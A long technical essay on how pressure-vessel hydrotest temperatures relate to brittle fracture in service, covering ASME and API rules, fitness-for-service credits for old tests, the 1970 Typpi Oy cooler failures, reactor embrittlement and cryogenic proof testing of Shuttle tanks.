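Lower and colleagues report that Section I, the American code for power boilers, has no toughness rules for materials but requires test water to be no colder than the surroundings and never below 70 °F (about 20 °C). This approach suits boilers, which are rarely cold under high pressure except during the test. The rule would have prohibited testing the Cockenzie drum with water at 8 °C, but the drum would probably have passed a warmer test with its 90 mm crack still in place.

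### What this leaves the test to prove

Both ASME and API 510 require the test to be warmer than the coldest service they permit. Safety at low temperatures therefore depends on the toughness requirement (the curves and the Charpy tests), not on the hydrotest. Lower and colleagues likewise write that the code as a whole protects against brittle fracture through material selection.

The gap between the test temperature and the MDMT affects whether the test covers service at the MDMT. If the test takes place exactly 30 °F (17 °C) above the MDMT with a factor of 1.3, the steel must keep at least 77 per cent of its toughness as it cools to the MDMT. On the Master Curve, it keeps about 81 per cent if the test takes place at its reference temperature T0, and at least 77 per cent for tests up to about 41 °C above T0. By these median values, such a test would just cover service at the MDMT. An unrelieved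 weld with 100 MPa of residual stress would raise the requirement to 85 per cent, so a test at T0 would no longer cover service at the MDMT.

In practice the gap is often much wider. Water freezes at 32 °F, so a crew using plain water cannot test within 30 °F of any MDMT below 2 °F (−17 °C). The rules also set no upper limit on the gap. If the vessel in the worked example, with −20 °F (−29 °C) on its nameplate, is tested in water at 21 °C, the steel can later be 50 °C colder in service. If the steel's T0 lies between those two temperatures, its toughness falls to between 47 and 57 per cent of its value at the test temperature. To cover the cold service, the test would need a factor between 1.75 and 2.1.

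The gap is deliberate, because the margins are meant to get the vessel safely through the test. They would be a poor basis for safety in the cold without the code's toughness requirement, and the arrangement is only as reliable as its assumptions about toughness.

### Weather, cargo and the temperature of the test

The British tank standard BS 2654 bases the design temperature on the weather and adds 10 °C for the warmth of the stored oil. At a site where the coldest day averages −10 °C, the designer buys plate for 0 °C. This method is simple and needs no knowledge of the process, but it fails if something blocks that warmth, as wax did at Amer. Division 1 has no standard allowance, so the designer must consider the conditions the vessel will actually go through, including upsets and autorefrigeration. This covers more dangers but makes it easier for someone to overlook one, as happened at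 Longford.

The US Coast Guard's rule for pressure vessels on ships is in the federal regulations, under eCFR's *Low temperature operation*. The version in force in July 2026 applies to steel under stress if either the operating temperature or the hydrostatic test temperature is below 0 °F (−18 °C). A cold test can therefore trigger the toughness requirements even if the vessel operates warm. This matters only for tests with a liquid other than plain water, which would freeze at that temperature.

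For liquefied gases the rule also sets a ceiling on the service temperature the designer may assume:

t_s = t_w − 0.25 × (t_w − t_B)

where t_w is the boiling temperature of the cargo at working pressure, which the designer may not take as higher than 32 °F, and t_B is its boiling temperature at atmospheric pressure. If a cargo boils at 0 °F under working pressure and at −40 °F when the pressure is gone, the designer must assume −10 °F (−23 °C) or colder. The formula thus builds in a quarter of the cooling that a complete loss of pressure would cause. It makes partial provision for autorefrigeration without asking anyone to predict a leak, though a full depressurisation would still take the steel 30 °F below the assumed temperature.

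The Coast Guard is stricter about pressurised cargo tanks that operate at ambient temperature. Their steel and welds must pass Charpy tests at −20 °F or colder, except for certain steels up to stated thicknesses. Normalised SA-516 is exempt up to 1.25 in, so the example plate would need the test only if the mill had not normalised it. The Coast Guard gives no credit here for spare thickness, whereas Division 1 allowed the same plate to be used down to −20 °F by calculation alone.

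### Brittle flanges and fittings

Exempting steel from impact testing means assuming that it is tough enough without checking. For pipe fittings and flanges, this assumption has recently proved wrong more often than code writers expected. In *Avoiding Risks of New Brittle Fracture Susceptibility in Carbon Steel Pipe*, Randhawa and Soltaninia (2018), of the engineering contractor Fluor, report laboratory tests on new carbon steel pipe, fittings and flanges from refinery and gas plant projects that followed ASME's piping code, B31.3. Some absorbed only 3 to 7 J between −10 and −29 °C, a range in which the rules accepted them without a test. For comparison, the brittle plate of the Ashland tank absorbed about 8 J at 4 °C.

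Up to 30 per cent of the materials tested had reduced toughness, and a smaller share behaved like cast iron. Engineers are more likely to send suspect parts to a laboratory, so the proportion in plants may well be lower. Randhawa and Soltaninia found no clear link between reduced toughness and the country or place of manufacture, and some manufacturers did not have the problem.

Parts of this kind had begun to fail in hydrotests and in service. The affected steel could be brittle at any temperature from −29 °C up to 15 °C. If a flange has a nominal limit of −29 °C, both ASME's margin and API's allow a test in water at 5 °C, well within that range. The margin is added to the MDMT, so any error in the MDMT carries over to the test temperature. Water at 20 °C would be safer for the flange, but a pass at that temperature would give almost no information about how the flange behaves in winter.

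Impact testing did not always reveal the problem either. A small percentage of ASTM A350 LF2 flanges certified for service at −46 °C broke in hydrotests. When investigators tested the steel from these flanges at that temperature, it too absorbed only 3 to 7 J. The results depended on trace elements and on how the maker forged the part. The standard sampling method could miss bad material, so the investigators developed a new one. They also developed an ultrasonic test for installed parts, which agreed with laboratory results more than 95 per cent of the time. If that figure holds up in wider use, owners could check installed flanges without cutting them up.

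These findings cast doubt on the suggestion in ASME's 2009 report that steels made by modern methods might deserve more credit for toughness and a move to more favourable curves. That may be true of much modern plate, but it is not safe to assume for every product that shares a specification. The evidence against it is strongest for flanges and fittings, whose low toughness Prueter described in 2024 as widely recognised.

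### Inconsistent codes and proposals for change

A second criticism, from Inspectioneering, is that the screening procedures in the ASME and API codes have "significant inconsistencies and inadequacies", including those in the 2016 edition of API 579, the standard for assessing equipment already in use. For example, Division 1 lowers the temperature limit by 30 °F for heat treatment after welding if the code did not require that treatment. The piping code B31.3 gives no such reduction, according to E2G's *Establishing Fracture Mechanics Based on Minimum Allowable Temperatures for Low-Temperature Applications*, even though heat treatment has a large effect on the flaw size that a weld can tolerate.

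The 2014 edition of B31.3 removed mandatory heat treatment for carbon steel of any thickness, and Prueter discusses the risks of this change. A pipe fabricator under that code does not have to heat-treat the welds, and doing so does not lower the temperature limit. The same steel with the same weld can have a different temperature limit in a vessel than in the pipe attached to it.

Engineers have proposed several remedies that use fracture mechanics. E2G, a consulting firm, developed a piping procedure based on Bulletin 562 of the Welding Research Council, which publishes research that code committees draw on. The procedure accounts for the benefit of heat treatment when setting the minimum allowable temperature. Prueter proposed changes to the screening rules of API 579 in 2023, and the Council's Bulletin 599 contains further proposals. The contents of a bulletin become binding only when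 a committee writes them into a code.

The core of the American rule has changed little since then. Lower and colleagues compared the 2007 and 2021 editions of Division 1 and found the same figure for the required Charpy energies and nearly the same wording for the exemption curves, the main difference being a clearer statement of which thickness counts. API's 2024 draft kept the 2006 margins for the test itself.

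Buyers can go beyond the code by ordering normalised steel, specifying Charpy tests on flanges that the curves exempt, and requiring heat treatment of welds in cold service. For vessels already built, Prueter recommends operating controls that limit how cold the metal gets, and inspections for flaws well below the critical size.

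## Does an old hydrotest still count when the service or the steel has changed?

The owner of a vessel built before 1987 can no longer choose tougher steel for it, but may still have the record of a hydrotest. Part 3 of API 579-1/ASME FFS-1, the joint American standard for deciding whether equipment in use is fit for service, lets an engineer use such a test to lower the vessel's temperature limit. The standard began in 2000 as an API recommended practice which, as Sims notes, adapted ASME's 1987 rules for new vessels. Relying on an old test makes sense only while the steel and its cracks stay much as they were on the day of the test.

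### The coldest exposure and the allowable temperature

Under Part 3, a vessel passes if its critical exposure temperature (CET) is no colder than its minimum allowable temperature (MAT). The CET is the lowest temperature the metal could reach in operation, in an upset or from the weather (Macejko and Dux). The standard defines the MAT as the coldest metal temperature permissible for a given material and thickness (quoted in Garic 2022, *FFS Forum*). Each component has its own MAT, and the warmest one governs the whole vessel.

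Stress falls with pressure, so engineers usually calculate the MAT at several pressures and compare each value with the coldest temperature the metal could reach at that pressure. When a vessel of liquefied gas loses pressure, the coldest temperatures follow the liquid's boiling curve, and every point on that curve has to be at least as warm as the MAT at the same pressure.

E2G's *Petition for Modifications to Title 8, Chapter 4, Subchapter 15, Article 18* (2021) describes the standard's three levels of assessment. Level 1 is the simplest and most conservative, and plant inspectors may carry it out. For brittle fracture, the inspector needs little more than the type of steel and its thickness to read the MAT off the exemption curves. Level 2 adds calculation and allows credit for factors such as low stress. At Level 3, a specialist assumes a crack is present and calculates whether it would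 run.

Benac and colleagues apply the method to two high-pressure separators from the early 1960s. One has a stress-relieved shell 33 mm thick. It runs at −4 °C and about three-quarters of its permitted pressure, and could cool to about −33 °C while losing pressure. Nobody could find Charpy test records, and the vessel failed the Level 2 screening. Its owner could pay for a Level 3 analysis, add alarms and controls to keep the metal warmer, or replace the vessel. The other separator passed for both normal operation and loss of pressure. Its heads are 95 mm thick, which would normally make it the greater risk, but the mill had made its steel fine-grained, with guaranteed toughness at −46 °C.

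A Level 3 analysis can permit colder service without new tests of the steel, but the result then depends on inspection. Macejko and Dux describe 8-inch piping with a minimum design temperature of 20 °F (−7 °C). A hazard review found that the piping could get colder than that. The analysis showed that it could tolerate temperatures below 20 °F with a crack either 1.6 mm or 3.2 mm deep. This result is valid only if inspectors can reliably find cracks of the assumed size.

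An assessment can also go out of date because the rules have changed. E2G petitioned California's safety board because the state's regulations still cited the 2000 edition of the fitness-for-service standard, and some equipment that passed under it would fail under later editions. The standard's committee had judged the screening for some flanges and nozzles inadequate. In the 2021 edition, API/ASME's *Fitness-For-Service*, the temperature limit for common flanges left as forged is −29 °C for those made before 1989 and −18 °C (0 °F) for later ones. The committee's reasons include a 1996 report of flange failures at Amoco plants and the 1998 failure of a flange installed in 1990.

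The 2021 edition also limits how far low stress can reduce the MAT. For a part left as welded, the reduction stops at −48 °C. It can continue to −104 °C if the part has had post-weld heat treatment, or if its steel passed an impact test at −46 °C or colder. The edition gives no credit for heat treatment where a later repair used a substitute method, such as high preheat. Sudden chilling that fails a screening check requires a Level 3 analysis.

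### Credit for a passed test

The hydrotest credit is part of Level 2. An engineer posting as tr6 on a professional forum says it is in paragraph 3.4.3.2 and an accompanying chart. The vessel being discussed dated from 1967, and its owner had since realised that it could autorefrigerate. It failed the assessment because its MAT was warmer than the boiling curve of its contents. tr6 reads the paragraph to mean that a field hydrotest can lower the MAT if there are no impact tests to rely on.

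The chart gives a larger reduction the further the operating pressure is below the test pressure. In one published example, a test at 1.5 times the design pressure allows a reduction of 17 °C (30 °F), so the MAT is 17 °C below the metal temperature during the test.

The screening condition gives a way to check whether 17 °C is reasonable. On the median Master Curve, the steel can cool by the following amounts after the test before its toughness falls too far for the test to cover full working pressure:

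| Test temperature | Cooling covered, factor 1.3 | Cooling covered, factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C below T0 | 25 °C | 41 °C |
| At T0 | 21 °C | 34 °C |
| 50 °C above T0 | 16 °C | 26 °C |

At a factor of 1.5, a credit of 17 °C is well below all three figures. That margin is needed because 100 MPa of residual stress in an unrelieved weld would reduce the last column to between 16 and 24 °C. The protection that a warm overload gives existing cracks, which Bell describes, adds some margin. On these figures, the credit is about as large as a test can justify for a vessel with untreated welds, and moderately cautious for one with treated welds.

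The calculation becomes less useful at lower pressures. Suppose a vessel passes a test at 1.5 times its working pressure, at T0, and later cools while holding only 40 per cent of its working pressure. If only the stress from pressure is counted, the test covers any temperature, because the Master Curve never falls far enough to fail the condition. If 100 MPa of weld stress is added, the test covers a drop of about 65 °C, because the weld then contributes more stress than the pressure does.

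### When the margin cancels the credit

In another post, tr6 describes a practical problem with the credit. Several vessels from the 1960s could autorefrigerate, and a Level 1 assessment gave them a MAT of 89 °F (32 °C) at full working pressure. They failed the assessment at all pressures from 40 per cent of that level upwards. A new hydrotest at 1.5 times the working pressure would lower the MAT enough. But the usual margin for a safe test is 30 °F above the MAT, so the metal would have to be at 119 °F (48 °C). tr6 calls this "kind of impractical" for a vessel 9 ft (2.7 m) across and 80 ft (24 m) long.

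Warming the vessel's roughly 144 cubic metres of water from 15 to 48 °C would take about 20 gigajoules, the heat in about 550 litres of diesel fuel. The larger problem is that the margin and the credit cancel at full pressure. If the crew tests at 119 °F and the engineer then subtracts a credit of 30 °F, the MAT is 89 °F again. The test would help only at reduced pressures, where the credit is larger.

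To lower the limit at full pressure, the crew has to test colder than the margin recommends and accept a greater risk of breaking the vessel. The question in the post is whether this is reasonable, given that the vessels probably passed a test at ambient temperature when new. That history is reassuring if nothing has changed, because a vessel that has carried a load at some temperature should carry it again. After 40 years, though, the owner would have to rule out new cracks, weld repairs and loss of toughness, and an inspection before the new test would matter more than the original result.

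A written temperature from the original test would have been more useful than another test, because a MAT can't be calculated from "probably ambient". If the maker had recorded a metal temperature of 60 °F (16 °C) at 1.5 times the working pressure, and the vessel had not deteriorated since, a credit of 30 °F would give a MAT of 30 °F (−1 °C).

### Doubts about an old boiler drum

The credit can look strange in practice, as in another engineer's published question about a boiler's upper drum, made in about 1958 from Australian steel 77 mm thick. The maker had stress-relieved the drum and X-rayed all its welds. The exemption curve gave it a MAT of 44 °C. The engineer tested it at 1.5 times the design pressure with the metal at 44 °C, leaving out the extra 17 °C because the drum had reportedly survived colder tests. Subtracting the credit lowered the MAT to 27 °C.

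The boiler also had a lower drum of the same steel, about 70 mm thick. The water entered through the upper drum, and the lower drum's recorded temperature during the same test was only 28 °C, which was 14.5 °C below its limit from the curve.

| Drum | MAT from the curve | Metal temperature in the test | MAT with credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, 77 mm | 44 °C | 44 °C | 27 °C |
| Lower, about 70 mm | 42.5 °C | 28 °C | 11 °C |

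The engineer thought 11 °C was too low for thick old steel and preferred to claim no hydrotest credit for the lower drum, leaving its MAT at 28 °C. Steel of that period varied in grain size and impurities. The standard allowed no credit for heat treatment in walls thicker than 38 mm, so the engineer asked why it should allow credit for a hydrotest.

The arithmetic makes sense. The lower drum passed a colder and therefore more severe test than the upper one, so it has better evidence for cold service, although the test was also more likely to break it. Treating walls differently by thickness is also defensible, because a credit for heat treatment assumes that the treatment had its usual effect on thick walls, whereas a hydrotest loads the actual drum.

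But the engineer's doubt about variable steel is reasonable, because a crack that held at 28 °C could later grow into a less tough part of the plate. Claiming no credit for the old test is a sensible precaution when it barely restricts operation, as here. A boiler is normally hot when it is under pressure, so the temperature limit would matter mainly during a cold start or the next hydrotest.

The engineer also asked whether the lower drum's result could count for the upper drum, since the two were so alike. Adding 1.5 °C for the difference between their curves would give the upper drum a MAT of 29.5 °C without the credit, or 12.5 °C with it. Using the lower figure would be a mistake, because a similar steel specification is evidence about the upper drum's toughness but not about its cracks. A test rules out large cracks only in the drum that carries the load, and the upper drum might contain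 one that held at 44 °C but would propagate at 12.5 °C.

### Pressure limits that rise with temperature

A single MAT at full pressure is inconvenient for a vessel that starts cold and warms up, because the operators may have to wait hours before raising the pressure at all. A curve of permitted pressure against metal temperature, often called a minimum pressurisation temperature (MPT) curve, lets them raise it in stages. Welding Research Council (WRC) Bulletin 562, *Recommendations for Establishing the Minimum Pressurization Temperature (MPT) for Equipment* (2017), sets out a way to calculate one.

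The engineer assumes a crack, usually a quarter or an eighth of the wall thickness deep and six times as long as it is deep, and adds up the pressure stress, the residual stress in the welds and the stress from any stainless steel lining. For each pressure, the engineer then finds the temperature at which the toughness from the Master Curve equals the stress intensity at the crack. The bulletin also covers loss of toughness in service and the benefit of an earlier warm overload. According to WRC, the resulting temperature limits are generally lower than those in the construction codes, and the engineer can state their safety margin.

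As an illustration, take the poor steel of the earlier example, with T0 at 40 °C and a design stress of 138 MPa, in a wall 100 mm thick. Assume a crack 25 mm deep and 50 MPa of stress left in the weld after heat treatment. With a toughness that only one specimen in twenty would fall below, and no correction for the length of the crack, the limits are:

| Pressure, as a share of full working pressure | Minimum temperature | Minimum temperature if T0 rises by 30 °C |
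|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 36 °C | 66 °C |
| 75 per cent | 15 °C | 45 °C |
| 50 per cent | −18 °C | 12 °C |

Operators could begin raising the pressure on a cold morning and reach full pressure once the whole wall had warmed to 36 °C. The last column shows the effect of embrittlement. If the steel's transition temperature rises by 30 °C, every limit rises by the same amount, so a start-up that was safe when the vessel was new may no longer be safe.

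API/ASME included this approach in the 2021 edition. The new Annex 9J gives a fracture mechanics procedure for finding the MAT, along with a simplified screening version and adjustments for chromium-molybdenum steel in hydrogen. Inspectioneering (2019) had predicted that the rules would change, citing problems with imported flanges and with hydrogen in steel. The newer method does not need a past hydrotest, because the engineer assumes a flaw in place of one the test might have missed. It still needs an accurate value for the steel's current toughness, which an old certificate may not provide.

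### The Typpi Oy coolers, 1970

At the Typpi Oy ammonia plant in Oulu, Finland, high-pressure coolers broke at 58 per cent of the pressure they had held in their hydrotest. According to TWI, the set of four coolers restarted on 19 March 1970 after a two-week shutdown. They had been running at 230 bar for about an hour when two of the four forged steel chambers at their ends shattered, throwing pieces up to 250 m, and a third cracked. Nobody nearby had noticed a leak, and the instruments showed normal conditions. The gas entered the coolers at 10 °C and left at 3 °C.

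The steel had been brittle from the start. Its certificates showed 80 to 180 J in Charpy tests at 0 °C, but the broken chambers averaged 12 J at the same temperature. The maker had taken the test bars from a separate ring, which cooled much faster after hardening than the massive chambers and so developed a tougher structure. The chambers' nil-ductility temperature was 20 °C, well above the temperature of the gas passing through them.

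The investigators believed that the chamber that broke first had cracked slightly during post-weld heat treatment, when the furnace heated it too quickly. The treatment was also too cool to relieve the stresses in the weld or soften the hard metal beside it. The chamber still passed its hydrotest. During the year before the plant started up, the crack grew by stress corrosion, in which tension and a corrosive environment act together. Hydrogen from the process gas then made the steel even more brittle.

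According to the overload formula, if the toughness had stayed constant, a crack that only just survived the test would have had to become about three times as deep to run at 58 per cent of the test pressure. If the crack had doubled in depth, an 18 per cent fall in toughness would have been enough. A crack that was smaller at the time of the test would have needed more growth or a larger loss of toughness. The TWI account does not give the measurements needed to separate crack growth from loss of toughness.

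The hydrotest gave no lasting protection because the crack grew while the plant was not running, even though the test pressure was more than 1.7 times the pressure at fracture, which would usually seem a generous margin. The hydrotest record was accurate, but the owner would have needed to inspect the welds again before start-up to know whether it still applied. An impact test on metal from a chamber, rather than the ring, could have revealed the low toughness before the hydrotest.

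### Reactors that become brittle in hot service

Refineries use thick-walled reactors of chromium-molybdenum steel to treat oil with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. Long exposure to temperatures between about 343 and 577 °C can cause temper embrittlement in some of these steels, which raises their transition temperature. The steel usually stays tough while hot, so operators may not notice the embrittlement, but the vessel can be brittle during shutdown or startup. According to Inspectioneering (2023), pressure-temperature limits are especially relevant to these reactors.

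Hydrogen adds to the danger because it dissolves in the steel while the reactor is hot and can lower the toughness once the wall cools. It can also collect at the tip of a crack and make the crack grow slowly, at a stress intensity too low to cause a fast fracture. This growth happens in small steps during start-ups and shutdowns, so it usually takes several cycles to produce a dangerous crack.

Macejko and Dux analysed one such reactor, built in 1987, with a shell 205 mm thick and an internal diameter of 4.1 m. When new, the steel absorbed an average of 54 J in impact tests at −29 °C. The reactor had since operated between 360 and 393 °C, within the range for temper embrittlement. The owner wanted to start it up faster. The engineers assumed a crack 25 mm deep and 150 mm long, used a toughness value that only 5 per cent of specimens would fall below, and reduced it for both kinds of embrittlement.

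The limits for fast fracture were much less restrictive than the owner's existing limits, but over part of the pressure range, preventing all slow crack growth would have required a warmer limit. The owner adopted the fast-fracture limits, which greatly shortened start-ups, and planned inspections to catch slow growth. This is reasonable if the inspections can find cracks through or beneath the stainless steel lining while they are still small enough not to reach 25 mm before the next inspection. Otherwise, the faster start-ups rely on an unverified assumption about crack size.

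The standard does not allow the Level 2 hydrotest credit for a reactor like this. Macejko and Dux quote its instruction to use Level 3 wherever environmental cracking or a loss of toughness is possible. The Master Curve supports that exclusion, because a 30 °C rise in T0 reduces toughness exactly as much as cooling the steel by 30 °C. A test at T0 with a factor of 1.3 covers only 21 °C of cooling and embrittlement combined, so after a 30 °C rise in T0, the old test no longer covers full pressure even at the test temperature.

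The original test temperature may be unsafe for a second hydrotest if hydrogen or heat has made the steel more brittle in service. A crew that repeats a successful 1987 test at the same water temperature and pressure would then be applying an overload to a more brittle vessel. The second test needs a temperature based on the vessel's present minimum allowable temperature (MAT), including the effects of hydrogen and heat.

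### Neutrons and the temperature of nuclear pressure tests

In a nuclear reactor vessel, the steel nearest the core becomes more brittle as it absorbs neutrons. Fast neutrons knock atoms out of place in the lattice and help tiny copper-rich clusters form. Both effects harden the steel and raise its transition temperature.

Appendix G to Part 50 of the US federal nuclear regulations requires operators to base their pressure-temperature limits for heating, cooling and pressure tests on the predicted condition of the irradiated steel. As the steel's transition temperature rises, the lowest permitted temperature for a pressure test rises too, so a test temperature that was acceptable in the reactor's first year may no longer be allowed in its thirtieth.

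The usual prediction comes from Regulatory Guide 1.99, issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In outline,

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

where CF, the chemistry factor, depends on the copper and nickel in the steel, and f is the number of fast neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, in units of 10¹⁹. The engineer adds the shift, and a margin for uncertainty, to the steel's original reference temperature. This is a measure of its transition obtained from drop-weight and Charpy tests, not the T0 of the Master Curve.

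For a weld with an assumed chemistry factor of 100 °F, the formula gives:

| Fast neutrons per square centimetre | Shift in reference temperature |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × 10¹⁹ | 42 °F (23 °C) |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 100 °F (56 °C) |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 129 °F (72 °C) |

The rise is fastest at first, with the first tenth of the 10¹⁹ neutrons producing more than two-fifths of the shift. If this weld set the limit and 100 °F (38 °C) was just warm enough to pressure-test the new vessel, the same test would need about 200 °F (93 °C) after 10¹⁹ neutrons, before any added margin.

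Nuclear rules also connect the test temperature to operation. An NRC history of the limits describes an early change that let pressure rise continuously with temperature. It also records a requirement that, while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction), the vessel be no colder than the minimum permitted for its in-service hydrostatic test and at least 40 °F (22 °C) warmer than the fracture calculation alone would require.

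An ordinary vessel may later carry its full working pressure at a lower temperature than in its test, but a nuclear vessel that has just passed a test near the minimum temperature will be at least as warm as it was in the test whenever the reactor is critical. Temperature alone therefore gives no reason to think the nuclear vessel's test was milder than operation, at least until further irradiation makes the steel more brittle. Faults that suddenly chill the hot, pressurized vessel are a separate danger, because a pressure test does not reproduce the thermal stress.

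Operators can also check the predicted shift by testing samples of the vessel's plate and weld metal. Many reactors hold these samples in capsules placed where they absorb neutrons faster than the wall does. Laboratories remove capsules at intervals and break the samples to measure embrittlement that the vessel has not yet reached. If the owners of the Typpi Oy coolers had kept samples of the chamber steel in the process gas, they could have measured its loss of toughness the same way, but they would still have needed an inspection to find the growing crack.

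## How can a test be made to cover service far colder than the test?

Most of the vessels discussed so far operated a few tens of degrees colder than their tests. A rocket's hydrogen tank works at −253 °C and a tank of liquefied natural gas (LNG) at about −162 °C, but a test with plain water can't go below 0 °C, where the water freezes. Engineers can cover such cold service by testing the tank cold, by testing it warm and proving separately that the metal stays tough at the service temperature, or by raising the pressure of the warm test. Builders of LNG tanks mostly do none of these and rely on the choice of steel.

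### Testing in the cold

Rocket builders often run cold proof tests (overload tests at low temperature) with liquid nitrogen, which boils at −196 °C and does not burn. The crew first dries the tank with nitrogen gas so that no moisture freezes, then lets in cold vapour and liquid until the wall is evenly cold. Gas above the liquid raises the pressure, and hydraulic rams can add the forces the tank will carry in flight. ECSS's *Structural design and verification of pressurized hardware* (2025), the European standard for space tanks, requires the crew to hold the proof load for at least five minutes. The crew then drains the tank, warms it and looks for leaks and cracks.

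Liquid nitrogen is an imperfect substitute for the propellant. It is slightly colder than liquid oxygen but only 0.7 times as dense, so the crew has to add gas pressure to load the bottom of an oxygen tank fully. It is 57 °C warmer than liquid hydrogen and about eleven times as dense. The Space Shuttle's external tank carried 231,000 lb (105 tonnes) of liquid hydrogen, according to *External Tank* by Welzyn, Pilet and colleagues. The same volume of liquid nitrogen would weigh about 1,160 tonnes, which the tank and its test stand would have to support.

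The weight of liquid nitrogen can be dangerous. In April 2020 SpaceX's Starship prototype SN3 collapsed during a liquid-nitrogen test in Texas, when its lower tank lost pressure and buckled under the full tank above. The upper tank normally holds liquid methane, which is about half as dense as liquid nitrogen. Elon Musk, the company's head, said the set-up of the test may have been at fault. Boiling is also a hazard, because a litre of liquid nitrogen becomes almost 700 litres of gas at room temperature, which can suffocate people in a closed space or burst a tank with a blocked vent.

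Chell and colleagues consider cold tests harder and more expensive, and recommend choosing the test temperature according to the test's purpose. If the test is meant to show that a component can survive service, engineers generally agree that it should reproduce the service environment. If it is only meant to screen out flaws, engineers should avoid anything that makes the screening harder. But cold can help with screening, because it usually raises the yield strength, which allows a higher test stress before the metal yields.

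Some engineers choose a low test temperature for that purpose, as a damage-tolerance handbook published by AFGROW illustrates. For example, the US Air Force loaded its F-111 aircraft at about −40 °C to find cracks in their high-strength steel parts.

A cold test may be the only convincing one for tanks made of carbon fibre and resin. ECSS warns that liquid hydrogen can cause fine cracks in a composite wall and weaken it. If no pressure correction can account for such an effect, the standard requires a test with the actual fluid.

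CompositesWorld's *NASA/Boeing composite launch vehicle fuel tank scores firsts* mentions a composite tank that failed after a pressure test on 3 November 1999. It was the hydrogen tank of the X-33, an experimental American spaceplane. Hydrogen had seeped through small cracks in the cold inner skin, and as the drained tank warmed, the trapped gas expanded and forced part of the outer skin off. A water test would not have caused the seepage or the expansion.

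NASA and Boeing tested a later composite tank, 5.5 m in diameter, with liquid hydrogen in 2014. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2014) reports that engineers filled it with almost 30,000 gallons (114 cubic metres) at −253 °C and repeatedly cycled the pressure between 20 and 53 psi (1.4 and 3.7 bar). The temperature and fluid matched those of service, so nobody had to calculate how the cold would change the material. However, the engineers had to handle about eight tonnes of a highly flammable liquid.

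### Proving that the metal stays tough

The Shuttle programme took a different approach with its last external tank design, the super lightweight tank, which flew 43 times between 1998 and 2011. To save 7,500 lb (3.4 tonnes), the builders replaced an established aluminium alloy, 2219, with a new aluminium-lithium alloy, 2195, in much of the structure. Welzyn and colleagues record that the programme planned no dedicated full-scale structural tests at cryogenic temperatures and had limited time and money for verification.

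Instead, every flight tank was proof tested at room temperature. Otte's *Structural Verification of the Space Shuttle's External Tank Super LightWeight Design* describes a water test for the oxygen tank, with a vacuum under its rear dome to increase the load there. The hydrogen tank was filled with nitrogen gas and pulled at the points where the orbiter and boosters would attach.

A test can cover much colder service if the metal is at least as tough at the service temperature as at the test temperature, because any test load above the service load then meets the bounding condition. Pickens and Tack (1995) say in *Al-Cu-Li alloys with improved cryogenic fracture toughness*, a patent held by the tank's maker, that equal or greater toughness in the cold is the property that makes such alloys suitable for launch-vehicle tanks.

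The reasoning dates back at least to *Fracture control of metallic pressure vessels* (Tiffany, 1970), which set out NASA's design criteria for such tanks. Chell and colleagues explain that Tiffany inferred a vessel's remaining life by comparing the stress intensity with the toughness under operating conditions, rather than from the ratio of pressures alone.

The new alloy did not always meet the condition. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997) records that the alloy's toughness at cryogenic temperatures was lower than expected, which forced changes to the test and verification procedures. NASA required tests on every production lot (a batch of plate made together). *Artificial Aging Effects on Cryogenic Fracture Toughness of the Main Structural Alloy* (Chen and Stanton, 2002) gives the guideline as a cold toughness above 30 ksi√in (33 MPa√m), which some lots failed to meet.

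Chen and Stanton studied one rejected lot and one good one. Both had been aged, which means heated mildly for a long time so that tiny particles form in the alloy and strengthen it. The table compares the usual treatment with a new two-step one of 20 hours at 132 °C and then 40 hours at 138 °C. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the ratio of test stress to service stress above which a warm test covers cold service.

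| Plate and ageing | Toughness at room temperature | Toughness at −196 °C | Cold value divided by warm value | Stress ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected lot, usual | 33.0 MPa√m | 27.9 MPa√m | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Rejected lot, two-step | 33.4 MPa√m | 37.1 MPa√m | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Good lot, usual | 36.2 MPa√m | 38.4 MPa√m | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Good lot, two-step | 38.2 MPa√m | 41.4 MPa√m | 1.08 | 0.92 |

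In the first two rows, the new ageing raised the rejected lot's toughness by about 1 per cent at room temperature and by 33 per cent in the cold. Only a measurement in the cold could therefore distinguish two tanks made of this plate, one with each ageing. A proof test at room temperature would have given almost the same result for both, although the tank with the old ageing would have been much more likely to break when full.

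The difference came from where the main strengthening particles formed. In the conventionally aged plate, they gathered along the boundaries between small regions inside each grain, which let cracks spread easily in the cold. Ageing at a lower temperature made them form throughout the metal instead and left the yield strength about the same. But the treatment took about 60 hours instead of 30 to 35, so Chen and Stanton recommended it only for poor lots.

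By Otte's figures, the proof test would not have covered a tank made from the rejected plate. The smallest overload it demonstrated was 1.12 times the flight limit load for the hydrogen tank and 1.17 for the oxygen tank, both short of 1.18. (HAER's *Space Transportation System*, a historical record of the Shuttle, gives 1.13 or more for both.) The true shortfall may have been larger, because Otte's figures describe strength and seem to include a credit for the alloy's greater strength in the cold. The tank was safe to accept on a warm test because the plate tests kept such metal out of it.

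Chen and Stanton also tried the whole sequence on small cracked samples of the re-aged plate. One sample broke at room temperature at 526 MPa. Another survived a proof load of 511 MPa, presumably also at room temperature, and then broke at 587 MPa at −197 °C. The second sample's proof load was within 3 per cent of the stress that broke the first, yet the sample still carried 15 per cent more than that load in the cold. The method depends on this result, which rests on one sample at each temperature.

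The rejected lot lost 15 per cent of its toughness in the cold, although according to AFGROW's handbook the toughness of aluminium alloys hardly changes with temperature. That may be a fair rule for established alloys, but an engineer who relied on it would have had no reason to test this lot cold.

A weakness of the guideline is that it sets a minimum for cold toughness but no limit on the ratio between room-temperature and cold toughness. A plate lot with a toughness of 42 MPa√m at room temperature and 34 MPa√m in the cold would meet the guideline, but its proof test would need a stress ratio of 1.24. Engineers who want to rely on the test for cold service should check both the cold toughness and the toughness ratio.

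The plate tests also stopped at −196 °C, while the hydrogen tank operated at −253 °C. The programme partly filled this gap by stretching a section of hydrogen-tank panel in two directions at −253 °C. Plate tests give little information about welds, and each tank had more than half a mile (0.8 km) of them. Welzyn and colleagues report that the first welds in the new alloy lost strength in the cold, so the builders changed the welding wire. The new wire made weaker welds, which then had to be thicker.

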